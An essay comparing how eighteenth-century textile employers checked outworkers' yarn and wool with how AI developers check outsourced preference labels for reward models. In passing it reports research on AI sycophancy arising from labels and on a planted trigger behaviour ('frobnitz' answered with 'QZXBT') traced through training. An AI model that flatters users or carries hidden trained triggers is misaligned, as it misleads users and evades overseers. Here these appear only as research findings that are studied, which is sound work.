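# Quality control of work done out of sight: the putting-out system and outsourced human feedback for AI training

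## Home workers for merchants and paid raters for AI developers

In the putting-out system, a merchant or manufacturer owned the raw materials and paid people to process them at home. The system produced most English textiles in the eighteenth century, and merchants in Europe and America also used it for shoes, cutlery, books and metal goods. The home workers, or outworkers, generally owned their simple tools, chose their own hours and received a set price for each piece. Their employer saw the materials that went out and the product that came back, but not the work itself.

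AI developers now buy human judgement on terms that look rather similar to those of the putting-out system. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns partly from people who judge its answers. These people, called labellers, usually work for an outside company and often from home. The developer cannot tell from a judgement alone whether the labeller thought before giving it. English textile employers struggled with a version of this problem for more than two centuries and left a good record of what they tried. How much of their experience applies to labelling is an open question, because their workers returned yarn rather than opinions.

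### A pound of combed wool

Worsted is yarn or cloth made from combed, long-fibred wool. *Spinners and the Law* (2013), by the historian John Styles, covers the trade from 1550 to 1800 in enough detail to trace a pound of wool through it.

In the late eighteenth century, a manufacturer near Bradford or Halifax, in Yorkshire, would pay a woolcomber to comb the wool, sort it according to the fineness of yarn he wanted, and send a pound of it to an agent in a distant village. The agent was often a shopkeeper, presumably because spinners came to the shop anyway. The manufacturer also specified the fineness, which the trade measured in hanks to the pound. A Yorkshire hank was 560 yards of yarn, or 560 turns of a reel one yard round. For an order of twenty-four hanks, the spinner had to draw 13,440 yards of even thread, a little over seven and a half miles, from her pound of wool. She spun it at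 home, wound it into hanks on a reel and handed it back for the piece rate for that fineness. The yarn then went back to the manufacturer, who gave it to a weaver he also paid.

Worsted spinners worked with wool that belonged to the manufacturer throughout, whereas many English linen spinners grew or bought their own flax and sold the yarn. A worsted spinner who returned a short hank therefore cheated an employer rather than a customer, and might still have some of the employer's wool at home.

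Most of the spinners were women, although in some poor upland parts of north-west Yorkshire up to a quarter were men. A 1774 estimate put the spinners of the Yorkshire industry at more than three for every comber or weaver. This was probably because a hand spinner made only one thread at a time, and a weaver used yarn much faster than one spinner could supply it. Many women also fitted spinning around household work, so more of them were needed to keep each weaver supplied.

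Manufacturers therefore soon ran out of nearby spinners. By 1790, Styles reports, firms around Bradford and Halifax were putting out wool forty to fifty miles away, to mid-Cheshire in one direction and Swaledale in the other. The Norwich industry reportedly drew its yarn from similar distances a century earlier. A manufacturer could not drop in on a spinner that far away and probably did not know her name.

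Wool manufacturers in Yorkshire and Essex mostly ran every stage themselves, from combing to weaving. In Norwich, master woolcombers and yarnmakers put wool out to spinners across East Anglia and sold the finished yarn to master weavers, of whom the city had about five hundred in 1719. Styles suggests that this suited Norwich because its weavers made a huge and fast-changing range of fine fabrics, and specialist suppliers could provide so many sorts of yarn more easily than a small weaving master with his own spinners. The drawback was that bad thread caused trouble for the weavers, who did not employ the spinners who had made it.

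Employers had good reasons to accept work done out of their sight. Finkin (2016), in *Beclouded Work In Historical Perspective*, uses an older analysis by the economists Jill Rubery and Frank Wilkinson to review them, and finds each already present in the wool trade of Renaissance Florence. The employer needed no large workshop. Because he paid by the piece, slow work cost him nothing and he could do without overseers. Scattered workers found it hard to organize against him. When sales fell, he stopped handing out wool.

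That last advantage came at the worker's expense, since she carried the risk of a bad season. Control was a problem for workers as well as merchants. Finkin adds that employers could tightly control home workers by paying late or withholding payment, and that a worker who took an advance against future work could fall into a debt that was very hard to escape.

### A preference label

*Humans in the AI loop*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the training of a language model in three stages. The model first learns from a very large amount of unlabelled text. It then trains on examples that people have labelled, to learn to tell right responses from wrong ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's rankings of the model's responses.

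Suppose a developer wants feedback on a model's answers to the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in a refrigerator?" The model produces two answers, a short one that is correct and a longer, friendlier one that gives the wrong number of days. The developer sends the prompt and both answers to a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labellers. The vendor's platform shows them to a labeller, who may be in Nairobi or Ohio. The labeller reads the answers, may or may not look up the fact, and clicks on the one they think is better. The vendor sends this choice, called a preference label, back to the developer with many thousands of others.

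The developer uses the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the commonest version the scores have to predict the labellers' choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is 50 per cent, and if the first leads by one point, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' labels as closely as possible. A careless label affects the scores as much as a careful one unless the developer has some reason to discount it.

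The developer then has the AI model write many answers, which the reward model scores. After each round, a training program adjusts the AI model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Labellers never see most of those answers. The reward model scores them by predicting what a labeller would have chosen, so a habit common among labellers can affect answers to questions that none of them read. If enough labellers prefer the friendly answer about rice because they did not check the number, the model learns that friendliness is preferred but learns nothing useful about rice.

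*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) divides data vendors into crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small tasks online from home, and outsourcing firms, which take on a whole data project under contract. The firms charge considerably more for each piece, and many AI companies pay it because they expect better data. Privacy International further divides the platforms into general marketplaces, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and businesses that deal only in data labelling, such as Surge AI and Scale AI. One company may trade under several names. Scale AI has recruited labellers through a subsidiary called Remotasks and, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (2025), also owns a platform called Outlier.

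*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found people doing data work for AI on company premises and in informal workplaces as well as at home. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) explains that contracts on the platforms treat client and worker as two independent businesses dealing at arm's length, but it also stresses that the supply chains behind AI now vary a good deal. A labeller at a desk in an outsourcing firm, with a supervisor in the room, is not an outworker in the old sense. Even there, the supervisor can watch the labeller's hands and screen and still not know whether the labeller is paying attention.

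Distance also hides the developer from the labeller. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation in which reporters from The Verge, a technology news site, met labellers in Kenya who worked for Remotasks and did not know that Scale AI owned it. Unlike Yorkshire spinners, who knew that they were making yarn, some of the labellers did not know what their labels were for, and the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

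Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), the vendor's own account of the trade, credits its workers with deciding "what 'good outputs' really look like". They may well have that large responsibility even though their work, according to The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026), is often low-paid, repetitive and precarious.

### Hidden action

Economists call conduct that an employer cannot observe, and so cannot pay for directly, a hidden action. They call the resulting problem moral hazard. Suppose a woman pays a dog walker £15 to take her dog out for an hour while she is at the office. The length of the walk is a hidden action. In the evening she can check whether the dog is tired, which would suggest a proper walk, but twenty minutes will tire a dog on a hot day, and a young dog may still be bouncing after two hours.

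The principal-agent model describes this situation in general terms. A principal (the dog's owner) hires an agent (the walker), who decides how much effort to make and would prefer to make less. The principal sees only a result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, so she can base the pay only on that result. If she pays a flat fee, a purely selfish agent does as little as possible. If she pays by result, the agent's pay depends partly on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want more money for taking it.

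The customer can also check on the walker now and then. Let g be what he gains by cutting the walk short, p the chance that she finds out, and L what he loses if she does. A selfish walker does the full hour when p × L is at least g. If a short walk frees time worth £6 to him, and losing her custom would cost him £60, a one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough. If he can find another customer quickly and would lose only £6, she has to catch him every time.

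The model leaves out honesty, pride in the work and fondness for dogs. Many dog walkers walk the full hour because they said they would, and many spinners and labellers have worked carefully with nobody watching. The calculation shows where an employer depends on such motives, but it isn't evidence that workers lack them.

The economist Jim Stanford writes in *Historical and Theoretical Perspectives on the Resurgence of Gig Work* (2017) that employers usually pay for time but want effort. They can try to address this by paying by the piece, and so only for output. Stanford points out that this works badly where output is hard to measure, and worst where quality matters as well as quantity.

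Yarn was easier to check than a preference label is. The Yorkshire manufacturer could not see the spinning, but anyone with a correct reel could count the turns in a hank. Employers used this count to detect false and short reeling, in which spinners returned hanks that held less yarn than the employer had paid for. A single preference label offers nothing comparable to count. A labeller who picks an answer at random will agree with a careful colleague about half the time, and the click looks the same in either case. The labeller's employer cannot see the effort, and usually cannot judge a single label without doing the work again.

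| | Worsted spinning | Preference labelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer hands out | A weighed amount of combed wool | A prompt and two model answers |
| What comes back | Hanks of yarn of a stated fineness | A choice of the better answer |
| What the employer cannot see | How the spinner spun and reeled, and whether she kept any wool | Whether the labeller read, checked and thought, and whether an AI tool made the choice |
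| Who stands between | A local agent, often a shopkeeper; in the Norwich trade, a yarnmaker | A vendor and its platform, sometimes under another company's name |

A developer who buys labels through a vendor is in roughly the position of a Norwich weaver who bought yarn from a dealer, because both depend on workers whom someone else recruits, pays and disciplines. The comparison is imperfect, since the developer supplies the material to be labelled, while the weaver bought finished yarn. But the developer is still closer to the weaver than to a Yorkshire manufacturer who employed his own spinners.

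### Earlier comparisons with piecework

Before chatbots trained on human feedback reached the general public in late 2022, several scholars had noticed that online work resembled older kinds of piecework. They were mainly concerned with pay, employment law and the future of work, and discussed the quality of the product mostly in passing.

Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi (2017) give the fullest treatment by computer scientists in *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*. They regard on-demand work, from Mechanical Turk to Uber, as a new form of piecework, and ask how complex it can become, how finely employers can divide it and what it will be like for workers. Their cases come from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries: London match-girls, railway engineers, home and farm workers, and the young men whom the astronomer George Airy paid by the piece for calculations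 he sent out by post. They conclude that piecework was limited to what employers could measure and price, and that online work is still as hard to evaluate as railway work was for the efficiency experts. They also expect online workers to find collective action difficult while they remain scattered and anonymous.

Airy had two people do each calculation separately and a third compare the results. Buyers of labels use a similar check. It was a good check for arithmetic, where two careful workers should get the same number, but two careful labellers may honestly disagree about which answer is better.

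Alkhatib and colleagues note that people wrote less about bad work by historical pieceworkers than they now write about bad work online. They suggest, among other possible explanations, that a foreman could watch the pieceworker and that a worker caught shirking could not easily move on. They leave a comparison of quality control in the two periods to future research. Their explanations may hold for the factories and railways in their study, but they do not fit worsted spinning, where no foreman was present. Employers there complained of spinners' frauds from the early seventeenth century onwards, and the complaints eventually led to the Worsted Acts of 1777 to 1791, which provided for paid inspectors.

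Stanford compares Uber with the putting-out system point by point. In both cases the workers supply the place of work and the equipment, the business in the middle controls access to customers, and its owners got around the rules of an established trade (the guilds then, taxi licensing now). In his view, only the digital system for assigning, supervising and paying for work is new. He concludes that gig work is a return to earlier practice, and that a shift in bargaining power between employers and workers explains it better than technology does. The comparison is persuasive about organisation but less helpful about checking, because an Uber passenger is present for the ride and can rate the driver afterwards, whereas nobody watches a labeller read two answers.

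In *The Time Politics of Home-Based Digital Piecework* (2020), the legal scholar Veena Dubal compares data work on Mechanical Turk with the sewing that immigrant women did at home for American garment manufacturers in the early twentieth century. She draws on conversations with workers, including a widowed mother in Appalachia who sometimes woke in the night to see whether she could claim a good task. The woman was paid by the piece, so she earned nothing for the hours she spent looking for work or for finished work that a client rejected. American reformers largely abolished garment homework by the end of the 1930s, partly because they believed it kept mothers from their families. Dubal argues for regulating data work rather than abolishing it, because some of these workers cannot take jobs outside the home, and she wants hourly pay that covers all the time they put in.

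Mika (2020), in *Digital “Putting-out System”*, likewise finds that labour relations in platform work resemble those of the eighteenth-century system. Among these writers, Finkin makes the claim most relevant to quality, that employers who put out mental work online keep the old system's advantages without its drawbacks. In his view, software can let employers observe workers again, and cognitive work does not offer the outworker's old opportunities to cheat.

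Finkin is right that labellers, unlike home workers supplied with wool, have no materials to embezzle. But he also quotes Herbert Heaton, the historian of the Yorkshire trade, whose list of home workers' tricks includes "imperfect or inaccurate spinning" along with embezzlement. A labeller can be similarly careless by clicking without reading, or by having an AI tool do the judging, for which vendors have since dismissed contractors. Monitoring software can record how long the two answers were on the screen, but it cannot directly record whether the labeller compared them.

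## What counts as good work: a length of yarn and a judgement

Checking returned work requires a standard. The Yorkshire manufacturer used the count, the number of hanks to the pound, which the spinner or a magistrate could verify as easily as he could. An AI developer has to describe a good answer in words, which labellers then have to interpret.

### The reel

Worsted manufacturers cared about the fineness of yarn because the separate threads showed on the surface of the finished cloth. According to Styles, one Yorkshire maker of shalloons, a worsted cloth used for clothes, needed yarn ranging in fineness from eighteen to thirty-six hanks to the pound. Finer yarn was harder to spin and earned the spinner a higher piece rate.

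A thread is too thin and soft to measure across, but its length and weight are easy to measure, and a longer thread from the same weight of wool must be thinner. A spinner needed only a reel to measure length. The cheapest kind, the reel staff, was a wooden rod with a crossbar at each end. The spinner wound the yarn from one bar to the other and back, so the rod was half as long as one standard turn of yarn, or eighteen inches for a one-yard turn. A letter of 1616 mentions a claim that every market town in Norfolk had two iron pins in a post, half a yard apart, for measuring yarn in the same way.

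Revolving reels were faster than hand reels but cost more. A snap reel made a sound after a certain number of turns, and a clock reel had a dial that showed how many turns the spinner had made. Without these aids, anyone winding several hundred turns by hand could lose count, so a hank a few turns short did not prove dishonesty. Jeremy's *British and American Yarn Count Systems* (1971) quotes an anonymous writer of 1733 who thought that nobody could be exact with a hand reel. In Ireland, the board that promoted the linen trade gave out ten thousand check reels in the early eighteenth century because they were more accurate.

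Reels and hanks varied by district. Styles finds little sign that this hindered trade between regions. Charles I's government tried to impose a few standard reels by proclamation in 1636, but failed. Manufacturers mainly wanted spinners to keep to the local measure. The 560-yard length may have been arbitrary, but it worked as a standard because spinners and manufacturers both knew it and could check it.

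### Thirty-five yards short

On 6 June 1785, Lancashire magistrates convicted two women of returning short hanks. Betty Dagnell, the wife of a labourer in Prescot, had used a reel of the proper size but wound too few turns, which was called false reeling. Her hank was 35 yards short, or about 6 per cent. Ellen Atherton, a widow from nearby Huyton, had used an undersized reel, which was called short reeling, and her hank was 15 yards short. If she made all 560 turns, her reel was about 35 inches round instead of 36.

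An inch is easy to miss, and Atherton may not have known about it. The reel probably had no maker's mark, since the law required reel makers to mark their work only in Scotland, and only from 1750, as Jeremy notes. Measuring a hank could show that it was short, but not why. Most offenders were convicted of false and short reeling together, and the employer lost yarn in either case.

Short hanks could cost the manufacturer in two ways. Suppose a spinner receives a pound of wool to spin at twenty-four hanks to the pound, which should give 13,440 yards, and every hank comes back 35 yards short, like Dagnell's. The manufacturer gets only 24 × 525 = 12,600 yards. If the yarn is as fine as he ordered, it weighs fifteen ounces, and the spinner still has an ounce of his wool. If it weighs the full pound, she has kept no wool, but she has spun a thicker yarn, of 22.5 hanks to the pound, which was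 easier to make.

| | Yarn returned | Weight | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hanks | 13,440 yards | 16 ounces | 24 |
| Short hanks, wool kept back | 12,600 yards | 15 ounces | 24 |
| Short hanks, coarser yarn | 12,600 yards | 16 ounces | 22.5 |

She could also do some of each. If she kept half an ounce, the count would be about 23.2. The manufacturer could work out which of these had happened with a reel and a pair of scales, without needing the spinner's account or anyone's opinion of the yarn.

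### Why careful labellers disagree

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints two answers to the question "What is the history of the bed?" as an example of a pair with no clear winner. Both trace the bed from simple platforms through the canopies of medieval Europe to the adjustable bed. The second has more about Egypt and Greece but also includes a sentence announcing what it is about to do, so a labeller who read both carefully could choose either.

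Labellers often disagree about which of two answers is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, labellers disagreed in roughly 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

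Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements to look for causes, and often found more than one for the same disagreement. The length of the answers played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, about whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Mistakes in the answers, which labellers may miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14 and 24 per cent of cases respectively. Identifying the causes also took judgement, and three of the researchers who classified the same fifty disagreements from each dataset agreed only moderately well.

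Disagreement can also be extreme. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated model answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. On each of the fifty answers selected for the most disagreement, at least one rater gave a 1 and another a 5. Most answers were presumably less contentious. The researchers also recorded how long each rating took, since an implausibly short time would suggest inattention more directly than an unusual score.

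### A coin toss and a minority view

Liu and colleagues describe a labeller by a single number, the commitment level η, which lies between 0 and 1. On each item the labeller judges with care with probability η, and otherwise picks at random, as if by tossing a coin. Let p be the share of careful people who would prefer answer A. The chance that this labeller chooses A is then

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

For the two histories of the bed, p may be close to one half. The formula then gives about one half whatever η is, so we can't tell from the labels on pairs like this whether the labeller read the texts. If p is 0.95, a fully committed labeller chooses A 95 per cent of the time, while one who always tosses a coin chooses it half the time.

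Suppose that 80 per cent of careful people prefer the short answer about necklaces, and that a labeller with an η of 0.9 judges a thousand pairs like it. The labeller judges 900 of them carefully and prefers the less popular answer in 180. On the other 100, the labeller guesses at random and picks the less popular answer about 50 times. So about 230 labels go against the majority, and 180 of them, or 78 per cent, are honest minority views. A developer who threw out all 230 would lose mostly good work and would still keep the 50 or so random guesses that matched the majority.

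The proportions are very different when the better answer is obvious. If 99 per cent of careful people agree, the same labeller produces about nine honest minority labels in a thousand and, again, about 50 from coin tosses. A minority label on such a pair is good evidence of carelessness, though not proof.

The model also makes the disagreements in MultiPref harder to interpret. Four people judged each pair. If each had an η of 0.9, the chance that at least one of them picked the other answer by accident would be about 19 per cent, even on a pair where all careful people agree. A later reader might notice that the answers differ in length and attribute the split to taste. Carelessness at that level could not account for all of the 39 per cent, so Zhang and colleagues are probably right that much of the disagreement is real. But finding a sensible reason for a split does not show that the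 labellers had that reason in mind.

*Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 paper on disagreement among labellers, separates systematic from random variation. Somebody who reliably prefers short answers will leave a pattern over many labels, while somebody choosing at random will not. The pattern can't be seen in a single label, so employers need the tests of η that compare a labeller's answers over many items.

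A constant η is a simplification, since labellers get tired and may skim long answers more than short ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also gives a version in which carelessness is a matter of degree. It multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores, in the formula used to train reward models, by a number between 0 and 1. With a gap of six points, a fully committed labeller, whose number is 1, picks the better answer more than 99 per cent of the time. A labeller whose number is one half picks it about 95 per cent of the time, whereas the coin-toss model with an η of one half gives only about 75 per cent. The graded version seems closer to how a tired person reads, since a tired person still notices obvious differences. Neither version fits a labeller who always clicks on the longer answer, because that choice takes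 no care but is not random.

### Bad labels in the finished model

Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to find a bad label's effect in the model it helped to train, so a developer who learns little from single labels can't easily judge labellers by the model either. A weaver could at least see where a thick thread was in his cloth, even if he no longer knew who had spun it. The developer pools each person's labels with other people's, and often with AI-generated data, before training one model on all of it. Each label shifts the reward model's scores slightly, and thousands of others shift the same scores.

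Researchers can estimate what one training example contributed by using an influence function, which estimates how a model's errors on a set of test examples would change if that example counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this on reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. In training sets of 15,000 labels, they reversed about 7 per cent to favour long answers in one experiment and about 4 per cent to favour flattering answers in another. Influence functions detected the reversed labels better than the other methods in the study. People then checked 100 labels that influence functions had flagged in the original data and judged 47 to be wrong.

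This method is useful for choosing which labels to check again, but it is a poor basis for docking anybody's pay. It also depends on test examples whose labels the developer already trusts, so it cannot provide a standard for good labels to a developer who lacks one. Min and colleagues used 2,629 such examples for length and 171 for flattery.

Tracing becomes harder at the next stage, when the developer uses the reward model to train the AI model itself. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", partly by giving extra reward to some of its responses early in training. Nautiyal then tested whether standard methods could find the responses that had received extra reward. A crude ranking of training steps by the size of their gradients, which determine how the model is adjusted, did about as well as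 methods aimed at the behaviour itself. For individual responses, the results varied between training runs.

This was an artificial habit in one small model, but its cause was known and concentrated, which should make it easier to trace. Real faults may have no such cause. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, also from 2026, on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. They found its sources so scattered through a set of preference labels that filtering them out meant removing much of the data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports more success in finding examples that raise or lower a model's rate of misbehaviour, but it offers no convincing explanation of why those examples matter, and the most influential ones differed between models.

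Random choices by many labellers partly cancel out, but a shared habit does not. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated sixty labellers who tended to favour answers signed with names associated with a particular group. They trained a model on these labels using a common method that needs no separate reward model. The model started out balanced between the groups and ended up giving the favoured signature a probability of 96 per cent.

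Ferrara and colleagues also prove that one can work out from a set of labels how biased each labeller is compared with the others, but not how much bias they all share. Similarly, a manufacturer with a roomful of reels and no yardstick could find out which reels were smaller than the rest, but not whether all of them were short. Even the comparison between labellers requires a record of who gave which label, and few public datasets include one. A vendor presumably keeps such records to pay people, but a developer who buys only the labels may not have them.

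### Yarn that no reel could judge, and answers that are right or wrong

The reel measured only part of what made yarn good. A spinner could return a hank of the right length and weight that was thick in some places and thin in others. In 1766 John and Nathaniel Philips complained to a supplier about 150 bundles of linen yarn with "bad uneven spinning and dishonest count". A reel would have confirmed the dishonest count but not the uneven spinning.

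Makers of woollen cloth, which used short-fibred wool, needed exact measurement even less. Their cloth had a raised finish that hid the threads, so Styles thinks the yarn's twist and softness, which no reel measured, could matter more than its precise fineness. Woollen manufacturers often paid by weight, with some allowance for fineness, and complained more about stolen wool than about defective yarn. They presumably judged twist and softness by eye and hand, and two experienced men could have disagreed about the same yarn much as two labellers disagree about an essay.

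Some labelling, however, comes close to measuring a hank. Liu and colleagues contrast language with pictures, where each image has a correct label. A developer can also check a sum, or run a program on inputs with known correct outputs. If only one of two answers gets the sum right, a labeller who prefers the other for its accuracy has made a mistake.

But knowing the right answer is not always enough to decide which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues found that labellers disagreed over a MultiPref prompt that asked, with eccentric spelling, for three times nine minus seven. The answer is 20, but one response said that it could not evaluate the expression and the other offered a possible interpretation. Similarly, when two programs both pass every test, the labeller still has to decide which would be easier for somebody else to read and repair.

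Even a task designed to have correct answers can divide people. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example in which a hundred people read that technological advances generally come in waves, and had to decide whether this means advances in electronics do too. Eighty-two said it does, 17 said it may or may not, and one saw a contradiction. The 17 could have been careless, but they may have read more closely than the majority, since "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

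## Keeping account of what was handed out

An employer who could not judge the quality of a piece of work could at least check whether all the material had come back. Textile manufacturers weighed the wool they sent out and what the worker returned. The two weights rarely matched because the wool lost dirt and short fibres as people worked it, so the employer also had to decide how much waste to accept.

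### Twelve pounds of wool

The *Cloths Act 1514*, an English statute on woollen cloth, put this check into law. Clothiers, the manufacturers, had to weigh out wool accurately with officially sealed weights, allowing no more than a quarter of a pound in twelve for waste. Whoever combed, carded or spun the wool had to return the rest by the same weights, without hiding any or adding extra oil or water. Weavers had to put all the yarn into the cloth or return any left over.

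Oil and water mattered because they could replace the weight of stolen wool. Suppose the clothier allows a ounces for waste, the wool really loses w ounces, and the worker adds x ounces of water. She can then keep up to

a − w + x

ounces before the scales show anything wrong. If she starts with twelve pounds, loses three ounces as waste and adds five ounces of water, she can keep six ounces and still hand back eleven and three-quarter pounds, which is what the Act would lead the clothier to expect.

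Wool can absorb a good deal of water before it feels wet. In 1774 a Gloucestershire clothier told the House of Commons how his workers took advantage of this. The pickers, who cleaned the wool, threw it on wet stones and kept one pound in twenty. The scribblers, who did the first rough carding, made up the missing weight with oil. Spinners held their yarn in the steam from a boiling pot, which could hide the loss of half a pound in every six. Weavers could keep five or six pounds from a sixty-pound piece, because the material was wet when they handed it over.

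The clothier was campaigning for tougher laws and had good reason to overstate his losses. In *Peculiar Perquisites and Pernicious Practices*, a study of the West of England woollen industry, Randall (1990) calls the figure for spinners exaggerated, but calculates what it would have been worth to them. A fast spinner needed about 24 weeks to spin the sixty pounds of yarn in a broadcloth. If she kept one pound in twelve, she would have five pounds of wool, worth about three shillings a pound. The illegal buyers, known as slingers, paid at most half that, so she would make 7s 6d (90 pence), or 3¾ pence a week. Spinning earned her about 20 pence a week, so the stolen wool would add 19 per cent to her earnings.

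Randall doubts that a spinner could have taken even half as much without getting caught. He estimates that a weaver who kept a pound of good Spanish wool from each cloth added about 8 per cent to his earnings. These sums were useful to a poor household, but the clothier lost about twice as much as the worker gained, because the slinger took the other half.

### Why woollen and worsted makers had different complaints

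Weighing worked better for some kinds of wool than for others. Woollen clothiers often gave short-fibred wool to one person or family to both card and spin. Carding, or brushing the fibres between boards set with wire teeth, produced waste, and the wool also needed oil. Styles points out that workers could use the waste and the oil to hide wool they kept. The clothier did not know how much wool had been wasted, or how much of the returned weight was oil.

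A worsted spinner, by contrast, received wool that had been combed and oiled. The comber had removed most of the short fibres, so she had little reason to lose much wool and no obvious reason to add anything. Missing wool was therefore harder to explain, though she could still dampen the yarn, and Styles allows that some manipulation may have been possible.

But the scales could not detect yarn that was too coarse, and coarse yarn spoiled the look of worsted cloth much more than that of woollen cloth.

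This helps to explain why worsted manufacturers worried less about theft than woollen clothiers did. Styles thinks the nature of the cloth was probably the main reason, but combed wool was also easy to weigh, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Careful weighing may even have encouraged coarse spinning, since a spinner who could not safely keep wool could still save herself some work that way.

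### Whose wool was it?

English law made it hard to prosecute a spinner for theft if she kept some of the wool she was given. The common law, developed by judges, defined larceny as taking goods out of someone else's possession. A clothier who gave wool to a spinner still owned it, but she now possessed it lawfully. As Styles explains, he therefore could not have her tried for larceny if she kept some. He could sue her for damages, but few employers would do so over a few ounces of wool worth pence. Parliament passed a series of statutes that let magistrates hear such cases quickly and cheaply, and set penalties.

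The common-law rule had an exception. The American case *Commonwealth v. Brown* discusses the English legal writer William Hawkins, who held that people entrusted with goods could commit a felony by taking part of them with intent to steal it. One of his examples was a weaver who took some of the silk he had been given to work. Lawyers had long applied similar reasoning to carriers. A carrier who opened a load and took part of it was guilty of a felony, but one who sold the whole load unopened was not.

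On Hawkins's view, a spinner who kept an ounce from a pound of wool might have been a thief, so the general rule was less certain than it sounds. This probably made little practical difference to employers, since a felony trial was not a sensible way to recover an ounce of wool.

Workers did not regard everything they kept as stolen. In 1757 clothiers in Colchester, in Essex, threatened to prosecute weavers who kept their thrums, the ends of yarn left on the loom after the weaver removed the cloth. A man and a woman were publicly whipped for keeping them. Clothiers in nearby Braintree and Bocking also demanded the thrums, then offered threepence a piece in compensation. More than 500 weavers went on strike. In a newspaper notice, they said that the thrums had been their perquisite, or customary extra, for several hundred years and that magistrates had repeatedly confirmed it. After fourteen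 weeks they accepted the threepence.

The custom went against the Act of 1514, which required weavers to return surplus yarn, but the clothiers' offer suggests that they regarded thrums as part of the weavers' pay. A Gloucestershire clothier said in 1802 that thrums certainly belonged to the employers but that they did not insist on having them back.

Historians disagree about how far the law turned such customs into crimes. Locker and Godfrey (2006) describe the keeping of leftovers as widespread and generally accepted by the eighteenth century, until manufacturers asked Parliament to stop it and a sustained legal attack began around 1750. The textbook *A History of Western Society* compares the practice to gleaning, the customary right of poor villagers to gather what remained in the fields after harvest. Styles is more sceptical and cites work that casts doubt on whether the new statutes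 changed customary takings into crimes once and for all. Randall also finds that tougher laws failed to stop the trade in stolen wool, which had become a well-organised black market by the early nineteenth century.

Custom seems a better defence for thrums than for steamed yarn. The Essex weavers defended their thrums in a newspaper, whereas a spinner held her yarn over a boiling pot to hide from the clothier that some was missing. But a right to keep waste gives people a reason to make more of it. Shipwrights in the royal dockyards could take home scraps of timber called chips, and officials complained that they cut up good wood to produce them. Styles's earlier essay *Embezzlement, industry and the law in England, 1500–1800* (1983) warns against blaming pilfering on the putting-out system alone, because the dockyards were notorious for it even though everybody worked on one site.

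### Short weight from the employer

Merchants could also use scales against the worker. According to *A History of Western Society*, weavers complained that merchants delivered underweight bales. Suppose a clothier records twelve pounds of wool but sends only eleven and a half. A worker who loses the permitted quarter of a pound and returns everything else will bring back eleven and a quarter, and will seem to have kept half a pound.

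Employers could use moisture too. Some hosiers gave out damp silk and later weighed the finished stockings dry, so that the knitter appeared to have kept some. Knitters also accused their masters of allowing too little for ordinary waste. In the late seventeenth-century ballad *The Clothiers' Delight*, a clothier boasts of taking threepence from a spinner's pay for a missing ounce. That was more than the wool was worth even at the price Randall gives for 1774, about 2¼ pence an ounce.

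The Act of 1514 offered workers some protection by requiring the same true weights to be used when work was handed out and when it was returned. But a spinner working at home presumably had no sealed weights of her own, and she risked losing the clothier's work if she disputed his figure.

### Data that can be kept and returned

Labellers receive prompts, model answers and instructions, which may be confidential, and sometimes whole conversations between a chatbot and its users. Weighing worked because a spinner could not both keep an ounce of wool and return it. A labeller can photograph a screen or copy some text and still return the label as usual, and the developer will not find anything missing because the original is still on its computers.

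Some of this data is very personal. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. They then summarise what the user seems to want, and rate and criticise a set of possible responses. The aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

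The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. The summary covers what the person has previously used the chatbot for and may include where they live. This presumably helps a contractor judge whether a response suits that user, but it also makes the user easier to identify. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that they did not think users knew people were reading the prompts.

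OpenAI says it first runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model designed to find and remove personal information. It acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, and can remove too much or too little when context is limited. A filter might delete a woman's name and telephone number but leave a remark that she is the only vet on a small island. Contractors are instructed to report tasks that contain personal information, but by then they have already read it.

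Filtering limits the harm a copy can do, but it does not show whether anyone has made one. The Project Lily story is based on leaked material, including instruction guides, workplace messages and real prompts. The ratings OpenAI received would not have revealed the leak.

Cox did not quote any of the prompts, to protect sources. OpenAI could perhaps have looked up who had opened a particular conversation. The Royal Navy took a comparable precaution from 1661, running coloured threads through its ropes so that officials could recognise stolen ones. A developer could likewise vary the wording of the instructions slightly for each group of labellers and use the differences to trace a leaked copy. Such marks are useful only once a copy turns up, which may never happen if somebody keeps it private.

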